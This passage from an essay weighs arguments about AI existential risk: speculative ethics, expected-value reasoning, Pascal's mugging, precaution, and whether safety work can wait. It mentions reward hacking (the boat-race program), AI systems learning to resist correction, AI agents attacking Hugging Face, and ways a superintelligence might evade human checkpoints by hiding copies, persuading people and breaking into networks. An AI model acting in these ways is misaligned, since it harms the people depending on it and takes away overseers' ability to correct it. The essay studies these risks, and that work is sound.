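Floridi also rejects arguments from exponential growth, because many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off. He cites The Economist's joke that, since the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. He would change his mind if anything in present or foreseeable computer science made ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. In 2022 he thought nothing did, arguing that today's machines have no more intelligence than an abacus and that combining things with no intelligence produces none.

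Floridi's distinction between the possible and the plausible is sound, but superintelligence is a poor match for the teapot, because companies are trying to build it and researchers can measure some of their progress. He also expects machines to perform more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability, without having any intelligence. He seems not to notice that the argument for danger needs only this performance. The program that circled for points in the boat race understood nothing and still did what its designers didn't want. A machine that could outdo everyone at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could be dangerous even if Floridi were right that it had no intelligence.

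To answer the argument, he would have to show that machines will stop improving before they reach that point. The turkey example shows that growth can level off, but not when.

### Reasons to speculate carefully

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thinks ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, even if it is neither a current problem nor a likely one.

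She is right that a speculative topic can be worth studying. Physicists were speculating when they asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the question was worth their time. But anyone who tries to follow her advice has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely each scenario is to decide which work would do the most good. Nordmann's complaint was that people skip this step, so her reply doesn't fully answer it.

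Armin Grunwald, who studies how to assess new technologies, accepts part of the criticism. He points out that ethical judgements about technology depend on assumptions about the future, so ethicists should examine how much anyone knows about those assumptions. He prefers to call such work exploratory philosophy. For example, someone might claim that doctors will lose the skill to check diagnoses if hospitals leave diagnosis to AI. This combines a measurable claim about the systems' accuracy, a guess about what hospital managers will do, and an assumption about how quickly unused skills fade. An ethicist can ask for evidence on each before deciding how worried to be.

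Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, offers a fuller procedure that separates problems that come with almost any version of a technology from those that depend on particular devices and uses. Nuclear power was going to produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it, so people could discuss the waste without predicting reactor designs. Badly specified goals look like the first kind of problem, at least for AI systems that learn from rewards. By contrast, we need a forecast to judge whether people will let an AI system run a power grid.

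Brey would examine a technology at three levels:

- the technology itself, where he would mainly ask engineers what it involves and what techniques may follow
- the artifacts that people may build with it, such as household robots or companion robots
- the applications, meaning how particular people use an artifact in a particular setting

For artifacts and applications, Brey says ethicists should start from existing forecasts, then question panels of experts, and make their own forecasts if necessary. This is the weakest part of his plan, because expert opinion did badly in the study of long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Brey is aware of the danger, and criticises a European project on the ethics of computing for aggregating other people's predictions without assessing how those predictions were made.

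An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School suggests, as a compromise, that the more an ethicist has to make up a technology's features, the more she should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations. On this view, she could imagine a perfectly obedient superintelligence to learn about obedience, but she shouldn't draft laws to govern one.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, though Szilard is a counterexample. His practical proposals were to test the elements and keep the idea secret, and neither depended on knowing which element would work. Speculation can also raise questions that people would otherwise never ask, one of the benefits *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* claims for it.

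### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts much of the criticism and still defends early work on AI. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues for anticipatory ethics, the practice of identifying a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its design and use. He thinks four conditions favour it:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
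2. The gap between a discovery and its use throughout society could be short.
3. The outcomes could be very good or very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing those outcomes in advance.

He cites "reasoning" models as evidence of rapid progress. These models can use more computation on a difficult problem and go back when a line of thought fails. Earlier language models used the same amount of computation for every word and tended to continue from their own mistakes.

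Lazar admits that the second condition is contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that turning new technology into useful products takes a long time. Lazar answers that companies can send a new AI model to billions of people as a software update. But a hospital that receives a model this quickly may still need years to reorganise its work around it. Lazar himself expects AI to spread quickly in some areas and slowly in others.

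On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with cloning. Ethicists can advise scientists on whether to proceed with cloning but can't do much to shape the process, whereas AI developers can build safeguards into their systems. He may be underrating other fields, since biologists built a safeguard into recombinant DNA research by switching to weakened bacteria.

His example of success is research on algorithmic discrimination. He thinks machine learning has done less discriminatory harm than readers of the early research might have feared, because the researchers exposed the danger and proposed remedies in time. He may well be right, but the harm would also be modest if the fears had been exaggerated from the start. Evidence of particular systems that developers changed or withdrew would strengthen his case.

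Lazar recommends that ethicists avoid false predictions by making conditional claims. They should ask which features of a plausible AI system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given existing institutions. He applies this to AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Agents may stay too unreliable for most work, come to match a competent computer user, or surpass people in every respect. An ethicist can study the consequences of each possibility without predicting which will occur.

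This approach leaves room for people to change the outcome. Lazar contrasts it with a strand of thinking about existential risk in which superintelligent AI will end human life whatever the world is like when it arrives. He sees the same mistake in early predictions that the internet would inevitably trap everyone in political echo chambers.

Nordmann would have little objection to a claim that stays conditional. But Lazar also says that conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype, which is too confident. Most of Nordmann's examples began as conditionals, and a newspaper can leave the condition out of a headline however often a philosopher repeats it.

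Lazar also limits how far ahead ethicists should look. His technological horizon is the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. He needs both limits. If an ethicist imagines any AI system she likes, she has almost no rules to constrain her and no way to influence a purely hypothetical system. If she also lets society change freely, she has to invent the whole world in which people use it.

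### Is transformative AI inside the horizon?

AI agents clearly fall inside this boundary. The harder case is what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly and radically change nearly every part of society and have capabilities that nobody can anticipate in detail. He takes seriously the doubt that predicting a world in which such a system has greatly accelerated science might be like predicting what would happen if a genie granted someone infinite wishes. He also acknowledges that philosophers might produce entertaining scholastic work that recommends nothing in particular and that everyone discards when better evidence arrives.

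He nevertheless thinks transformative AI is probably inside the horizon. He sees a non-trivial chance that people will build it within a decade, and if they do, he expects its basic design to resemble that of present systems. The companies that build today's systems will probably build it too, so people can influence them now. Large social structures change slowly enough that we know roughly what sort of world it will enter.

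He would place transformative AI beyond the horizon, and regard detailed ethics about it as neither feasible nor urgent, if it will not come from systems relevantly similar to today's or if the rest of the world will look substantially different when it comes. LeCun, given his doubts about language models, would presumably say the first condition holds. A long period of upheaval before transformative AI arrived would meet the second.

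Lazar notes that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 is architecturally similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This similarity supports his case less than it seems to, because someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 would not have known what R1 could do, let alone how people would use it. There is also some tension between defining transformative AI by capabilities that are hard to anticipate and placing it among the futures that people can understand reasonably well. Lazar partly acknowledges this tension and offers three ways to proceed, from the most cautious to the most ambitious.

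The first is to criticise what AI companies say they want. Suppose a company promises a safe superintelligence but has no plan for keeping it under democratic control. A critic can object to this without predicting whether the company will succeed. This objection is very close to Nordmann's question about why anyone should accept a promise now.

Another approach is to look for assumptions in existing political theory that such machines would violate. For example, most theories assume that all moral persons have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, but a software agent might copy itself or merge with another. The most ambitious approach is to work out an ethics for a transformed society. Lazar asks anyone who tries this to explain step by step how AI would lead from present institutions to new ones, and not just describe the result.

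### What 81 papers take for granted

To see whether researchers speculate carefully in practice, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates and screened the rest by abstract and then by closer reading, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defined AI and its risks, how it treated time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

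They found that many papers compared machines with people as though the two were competing, and that a considerable proportion brought up consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Authors often moved from AI to general AI without defining the latter or explaining how one would lead to the other. Papers that argue the danger depends on consciousness make their case harder to defend than it needs to be.

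Numerical estimates were also common. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another proposed that language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective. Several papers cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers, and its estimate of when human-level AI would arrive was soon outdated, which lends some support to Bareis and colleagues' view.

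Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, money or politics on which any future AI depends. One of the few exceptions was a paper by Thorstad, who doubts the intelligence explosion partly because hardware is becoming harder to improve. The omission also matters by Lazar's standard, since he requires a model of the institutions as well as the machine.

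Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers must treat as a priority. Their review shows that many academics have argued badly for the danger, but that doesn't establish their conclusion, because others may have argued well. The researchers admit that the two databases don't cover every view, and they left out books and technical reports, where much of the debate takes place. They summarise most findings with words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether a fault appears in 30 papers or 70. Their search ended in September 2024, before most of the recent measurements of AI progress.

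### Two claims under the same questions

One claim about AI agents, adapted from one of Lazar's examples, is that if people let agents shop and negotiate for them, the large companies that run the agents will gain more power over markets. Another claim is that if a fully developed superintelligence appears, it will take control of the world and humanity will not survive. Both are if-then claims, but they fare very differently under Nordmann's and Lazar's tests.

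| Question | AI agents | Fully developed superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim need a breakthrough? (Nordmann) | No, only more reliable agents | Perhaps several |
| Can anyone check the trend? (Nordmann) | Yes, by measuring reliability and market shares | Only for the systems that come before it |
| Will the system resemble today's? (Lazar) | Yes | Doubtful after many rounds of redesign |
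| Will the world resemble today's? (Lazar) | Largely | Probably not |
| Does the claim identify a hazard or predict an outcome? (Lazar) | A hazard | An outcome |
| Can people influence the system now? (Lazar) | Yes, through its design and through competition law | Only through its predecessors |

The claim about agents does well, but that doesn't make it true. People might easily switch between rival agents or run their own, and the large companies might then lose power. Economists could study whether this happens as agents spread. A writer could still overstate the claim by dropping the "if" and announcing the end of free markets.

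The claim about superintelligence does badly by Lazar's standards, even though he places transformative AI inside the horizon. He does so mainly because he thinks the first transformative systems will probably resemble present ones. That reason weakens with each generation of machines designed by other machines, and a fully developed superintelligence might come after many such generations. The claim also predicts how everything will turn out, which Lazar tells ethicists not to do.

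A prediction that fails these tests may still be true, and something beyond the horizon of what people can foresee could still kill them. But failing the tests rules out treating the prediction as established, or working out in detail how to live with a machine that nobody can describe.

One narrower risk merits attention now even if superintelligence never exists. If developers train systems much like today's to pursue goals over long periods, some of those systems may learn to resist correction. Researchers can test for this in existing models, and developers can change how they train them, without assuming an intelligence explosion. Resistance to correction is also a step in the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, so anyone worried about superintelligence has reason to start there.

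Nordmann's question about why anyone should accept a technological promise now also applies to superintelligence. A company that says it will build a superintelligence can explain today who would control it and who could stop it. If the company has no answer, people have a reason to object to the project, whether or not it would ever succeed.

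## How much weight should an uncertain chance of extinction carry?

Research on whether AI systems resist correction takes money and skilled people that could go to malaria or clean water instead. The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 100 lives for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) says that maximising expected utility, a closely related idea, is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to an end, though it faces serious challenges.

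Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses expected value to argue that reducing existential risk should be the dominant priority when we act out of impersonal concern for humanity. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save an expected 100 million lives. If minds can also run on computers throughout the reachable universe, the number of possible lives rises to 10<sup>52</sup>.

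He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the survivors' descendants might have a billion years ahead of them.

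Not everyone accepts the ethics behind this argument. Someone may believe, for instance, that we owe a great deal to people who exist but have no duty to bring happy people into existence. So we should also consider how strong the argument is without counting future generations.

### A case that counts only the living

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on research that cuts the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. About eight billion people are alive, so the research saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If the same money cuts the chance by only 1 in 100 million, it saves 80 lives, at $12.5 million each.

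*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) mentions two prices that help to judge these figures. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria, and many governments value an extra year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a year, if the average person has forty years left to live, a government would pay up to $2 million to save a life.

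| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | $5,000 | As good as bed nets |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 | Worse than bed nets, but a bargain for a government |
| 1 in 16 million | 500 | $2 million | The most a government would pay |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12.5 million | Too expensive |

The answer therefore depends on how much the research would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Someone who accepts the 3 per cent chance of extinction given by the median specialist in the 2022 forecasting tournament still has to guess how much of that risk a billion dollars would remove. To lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the money would have to remove one part in 3,000 of the risk. That doesn't sound impossible, but a badly chosen project could leave the risk unchanged or increase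 it.

### Does a later death count for less?

The catastrophe might be decades away, and economists usually give later benefits less weight. Pure time discounting gives them less weight simply because they come later. At 3 per cent a year, a life saved in fifty years counts as 1/1.03<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.23, of a life saved today. The 80,000 lives then count as about 18,000, and the cost per life rises to roughly $55,000.

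Parfit argued against discounting future harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on the grounds that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. If I shoot an arrow into a wood and wound a stranger, I am not excused because the stranger was far away, or because the stranger lived later. Discounting also leads to extraordinary conclusions over long periods. At 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

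Parfit agreed that people often have other reasons to give later effects less weight. Our descendants may be richer, for example, and have less use for an extra $100, but dying is no better for them than for us. If concern for the future would demand too much of people now, we should limit their sacrifices rather than pretend that later deaths matter less.

Uncertainty is a better reason to discount future lives than the passage of time. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something makes the research useless, perhaps because engineers abandon the kind of AI it concerns. The chance that it still matters after fifty years is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, about 61 per cent, so the expected number of lives falls to about 48,000. The formula resembles the one for time discounting, but here the 1 per cent is a factual estimate that people can revise. If the original estimate of 1 in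 100,000 already includes this possibility, discounting for it again would count it twice.

Even people who accept pure discounting can't easily use it to dismiss the danger from AI. If the catastrophe is ten years away instead of fifty, the 80,000 lives still count as about 60,000 when discounted at 3 per cent a year.

### How much future is there to lose?

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument but disputes his arithmetic. The 10<sup>16</sup> lives will exist only if humanity lasts for ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many who worry about existential risk put the current risk per century at 15 to 20 per cent. A seemingly tiny cut in risk would therefore require an enormous improvement, most of it in centuries that nobody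 alive today can do much about.

People gain much less if they can reduce the risk only in this century. If every century carries the same risk *r*, humanity lasts about 1/*r* centuries on average, so cutting this century's risk by an amount *f* gains *f* × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life. The figures below use Bostrom's population of a billion and a cut of 1 in 100 million.

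| Extinction risk in each century | Average number of centuries | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 | 50 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| None after this century | 10 million | 100 million |

The same cut saves 80 of the people now alive, so at a risk of 20 per cent future generations no longer dominate the calculation. In *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's related paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Harris notes that the case for reducing existential risk is, surprisingly, stronger when the risk is lower. If every century is as dangerous as Russian roulette, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this one.

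This changes how cost-effective real proposals look. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by a hundredth. In one of their models, this cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20 per cent risk from all causes in each century and assumed that the spending would help only in this one, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

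One reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will soon drop to a permanently low level. That would bring back something close to the bottom row of the table. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this drop, including that colonies on other planets would survive a disaster on this one, and that a civilisation with superintelligent advisers could foresee dangers better. But the argument is awkward to use on someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist, because it relies on superintelligence to make the future safe.

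Thorstad also doubts that so many people will live in the future. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if they settle at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born. But I distrust forecasts of family size as far ahead as the year 3000.

The record of long-range forecasts gives little reason to trust them, including the assumption behind Bostrom's figure that the Earth will stay full of people for a billion years.

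Yet a huge estimate of future lives can dominate the expected total even when it is very unlikely to be right. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that only 30 billion people are still to come, and gives a 0.1 per cent chance to Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup>. Bostrom's figure still adds 10 trillion lives to the expected total, more than 300 times as many as the likely scenario adds.

### The mugger without a gun

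Some philosophers think that when an improbable scenario dominates a decision like this, the problem is expected value reasoning itself. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, saying that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and will repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will repay him at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects an average return of 100 happy days for the one he gives up.

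Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that Pascal should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. People who gamble on such unlikely prizes will very probably end up poor, and they don't live long enough to keep gambling until they win.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that for any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than a modest certain good, a conclusion most people want to avoid. One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999<sup>2</sup> seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of success is below one in a million, but if every step is an improvement, the gamble is still better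 than saving one life for certain.

A critic can reply that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a lower chance of winning it. Wilkinson admits that this may seem easy to accept, but he thinks the further consequences are worse. If the critic says that extra lives add less and less value as the total approaches a ceiling, the importance of saving someone today could depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd.

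Wilkinson's answer to Monton is weaker. He says that so many people make moral decisions that even gambles with tiny chances will eventually succeed somewhere. But if ten billion people each took an independent gamble at Pascal's odds, the chance that any of them won would still be only about one in a million. Efforts to prevent extinction also aren't independent gambles, since they all concern the same species.

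Ignoring small probabilities causes trouble too. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over a century is roughly 1 in 3.7 million per day. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would ignore each day's risk, and so the whole century's. They could add the daily risks together first, but then they would need a rule for which risks to add. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

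### Is the risk from AI that small?

Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than the mugger's odds. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent is almost 40 trillion times as high. In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent and called this low result a radical claim. People sensibly insure their homes against less likely events. But they can also wrongly disregard small risks. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

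A donor also needs to know the chance that her money will prevent extinction, which may be far smaller than the chance of extinction itself. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and bases his case on the minute chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future. If 10<sup>52</sup> lives are at stake, almost any action with such a chance outweighs saving one life for certain.

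The argument that counts only people alive today avoids this problem. With eight billion lives at stake, a chance of one in 10 quadrillion is worth less than a millionth of a life, which is too little to justify giving a mugger your wallet. It is also reasonable to contribute a small share to a large effort, provided the whole effort does some good. If $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, a donor who gives $1,000 can claim a cut of 1 in 100 billion, much as a voter contributes to an election result. But if all we know is that an action might change the risk by one in a trillion, we can't tell whether it would raise or lower the risk.

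### Can governments use these estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that nobody has a sound method for producing the estimates. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can use physics and records of thousands of smaller impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but no comparable theory connects today's AI systems with a loss of control. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the higher specialist estimates were at least a hundred times the lower superforecaster ones.

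A forecaster can have an excellent record and still greatly exaggerate small risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, while another does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent, and so exaggerates one-in-a-million dangers ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, showing reliably which of them is better would take around a hundred million forecasts.

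They also object on political grounds that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage is not enough justification. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. They would reject such restrictions and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare events can still be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in the question, but there is a good argument for this view. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to set a budget. If it pays up to $2 million to save a life and turns down the $1 billion research programme, it is acting as though the programme would cut the risk by less than 1 in 16 million. Others can challenge that assumption more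 easily if the government states it.

One reader replied beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Another reader argued that everyone's estimates of AI risk lack a baseline. We know roughly how dangerous asteroids are if nobody tries to deflect them, but companies make their AI products controllable in order to sell them. It is therefore unclear how much risk would remain without extra safety work, and how much of it that work would remove.

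Very low estimates are also unreliable. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Bostrom makes this point about poorly understood dangers in general. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no model can estimate the chance of its own failure. They are right, but this problem applies equally to someone who is sure the risk is negligible and someone who puts it at 10 per cent.

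Their objection is strongest against drastic measures that would be worthwhile if the risk were 3 per cent but not if it were 0.03 per cent. It matters less for cheap research that would be worth funding at either figure.

### Precaution without probabilities

Perhaps people can choose sensibly without any probabilities. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology might threaten humanity's existence, people should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. He thought a person may gamble with her own life, but nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, least of all to make life better.

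Jonas's rule is a powerful objection to reckless ambition, but it gives no way to decide which bad prognoses to believe. If the mugger threatened to destroy humanity instead of promising happy days, Jonas's preference for the bad prognosis would give Pascal no reason to keep his wallet. Developing advanced AI and holding back may also both have bad prognoses. Advanced AI might end humanity, but without it people might fail to stop some other catastrophe. Bostrom counts even permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. If both prognoses are credible, Jonas's rule seems to forbid both choices.

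Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) is more careful. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Bostrom mocks maximin on the grounds that a physical catastrophe from a distant galaxy could destroy us whatever we do. Since every option has extinction as its worst outcome, he says, we might as well start partying. Gardiner avoids this by considering only realistic outcomes. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he also limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions:

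- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they find unacceptable.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the danger from AI meets the condition about probabilities, so their argument actually helps the case for precaution. Extinction is unacceptable. How much people care about the gains they would forgo depends on the precaution. A rich country would hardly miss $1 billion, but patients would care very much if a halt to AI development delayed new medicines.

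Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a halt would delay this by ten years. Ten million people would die who would otherwise have lived, or 1 in 800 of everyone now alive. If only people now alive count, the halt must cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800 to be worthwhile. Gardiner's principle doesn't forbid people to give up such benefits, but it can't require them to, because one of its conditions isn't met. They still have to weigh the harms and benefits.

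Gardiner also needs a way to decide which outcomes are realistic, and that involves a rough judgement of probability. Vold and Harris face the same problem when they say that scholars should separate plausible extreme scenarios, even very unlikely ones, from science fiction. One reasonable test is whether anyone can explain how the harm would happen and has observed part of the process. The mugger's magic fails this test, while the danger from badly stated goals passes it because of cases like the boat race. An intelligence explosion falls in between, since AI systems already do some AI research.

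## Should ethical work wait until general AI is closer?

Even if a danger is worth reducing, it may be too early to work on it. People who start in ten years may achieve more with the same money, because they will know more about the machines they are trying to make safe.

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, gave this argument its best-known form in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody can work productively on that now. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he made the same comparison about superintelligence and added that we haven't even landed on Mars yet.

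Ng claimed both that the danger is far off and that he wouldn't know how to work on it. People can sometimes work on a danger that doesn't exist yet. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists calculated whether one would ignite the air. But Ng had a fair point in 2015, when there were few systems in which anyone could study the problem. He didn't want to stop others from trying. Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying he had no objection to committees on killer robots, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

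Andrew Ng still thinks general AI is distant. In February 2026, he said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive a truck, was "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, but he was talking about evil AI, so he may not have changed his mind. Still, a research programme that takes decades has to start much sooner for a danger decades away than for one centuries away.

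Ng also thinks the danger is tiny. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. If he is right, eliminating the risk would save an expected 800 or so of the people now alive, and there would be little reason to make it a priority in any decade. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent would need another argument for his conclusion about timing.

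### Batteries and dinosaurs

The philosopher Nicholas Agar offers such an argument in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). Bostrom had urged people to delay human-level AI until they know how to control a superintelligence. Agar agrees that nobody knows how, but thinks we can reasonably expect to find out.

He compares the problem with planning for electric cars. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on a single charge. A town planner choosing sites for charging stations could sensibly assume that someone would build a battery that lasted for 600, even if nobody could yet. But it would be foolish to build cages for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that someone will fetch one by time travel, because no existing trend in technology leads to time travel.

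Agar thinks the problem of controlling AI, like the battery problem, can wait, because he expects the first machines that act for themselves to be clumsy. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, they will notice and programmers will correct it. Agar expects plenty of these "do overs" as machines slowly get better at acting, and he compares the process to bringing up a child. He also expects many such machines, some more sophisticated than others, to keep one another in check.

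Agar also objects to Bostrom's logic. Bostrom's thought experiments show that people would be nearly helpless if a superintelligence set out to kill them, but not that progress in AI is likely to produce one that wants to. Bales and colleagues noticed the same gap in the argument for danger. Agar is right that this helplessness is no reason for delay unless such a superintelligence is likely.

The battery comparison is less convincing. Engineers needed to improve the range of electric cars, which they had measured for years. Agar points to progress in what AI can do, but people need to get better at controlling it. Batteries also got better because companies paid engineers to work on them. If we expect progress because people will do the work, that expectation can't be a reason for everybody to put the work off. Agar might accept this, since he mainly opposes delaying AI and says it is good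 that some people worry about superintelligence, just as it is good that some worry about alien invasion.

One of his assumptions is now out of date. He thought programmers could rewrite any "offending lines of code", which would make machines easier to correct than teenagers. The behaviour of today's systems comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no line of code tells the system to ram people. Developers can retrain the system, but they may not know what else they have changed.

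His prediction about do-overs has fared better. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), Ng called this a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and credited OpenAI with taking security more seriously afterwards. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers have made aircraft safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

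People did get a second chance, as Agar predicted. But agents that can break into a real company aren't clumsy in the way Watson was, and people were slow to recognise what had happened. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Ng and Agar can also rely on trial and error only while the errors are survivable. This limits the comparison with aviation, because no air crash can kill everyone who might have learned from it.

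### Would people notice in time?

A related argument is that people can safely wait because they will have many opportunities to intervene. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) calls these opportunities checkpoints. An AI system needs electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people supply. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so the path to such an economy would be long, and people could intervene at each major step. A machine also can't use weapons of mass destruction unless it gets control of them, and people should raise the alarm if governments start building weapons that a machine could take control of.

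Until then, Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to look after us because it needs us, as we need the plants that make oxygen. Butler expected much the same in 1863.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in premises:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as building it, automating the economy and giving it access to weapons.
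2. At any checkpoint, people can intervene to prevent or reduce the danger.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

They separate checkpoints that come before superintelligence from those that come after it, and have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and hide copies of itself in many places. If power grids and banks had come to depend on it, turning it off could do great damage.

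Some claims about superintelligence follow too easily from its definition. If it is far better than people at nearly everything, one can always imagine it getting past an obstacle. Agar made this complaint about Bostrom. Richards and colleagues are right that dependence on physical infrastructure would slow a machine down, since skill at persuasion doesn't produce a chip factory. But the delay might not be enough, because a machine with money could pay people to build things without telling them why.

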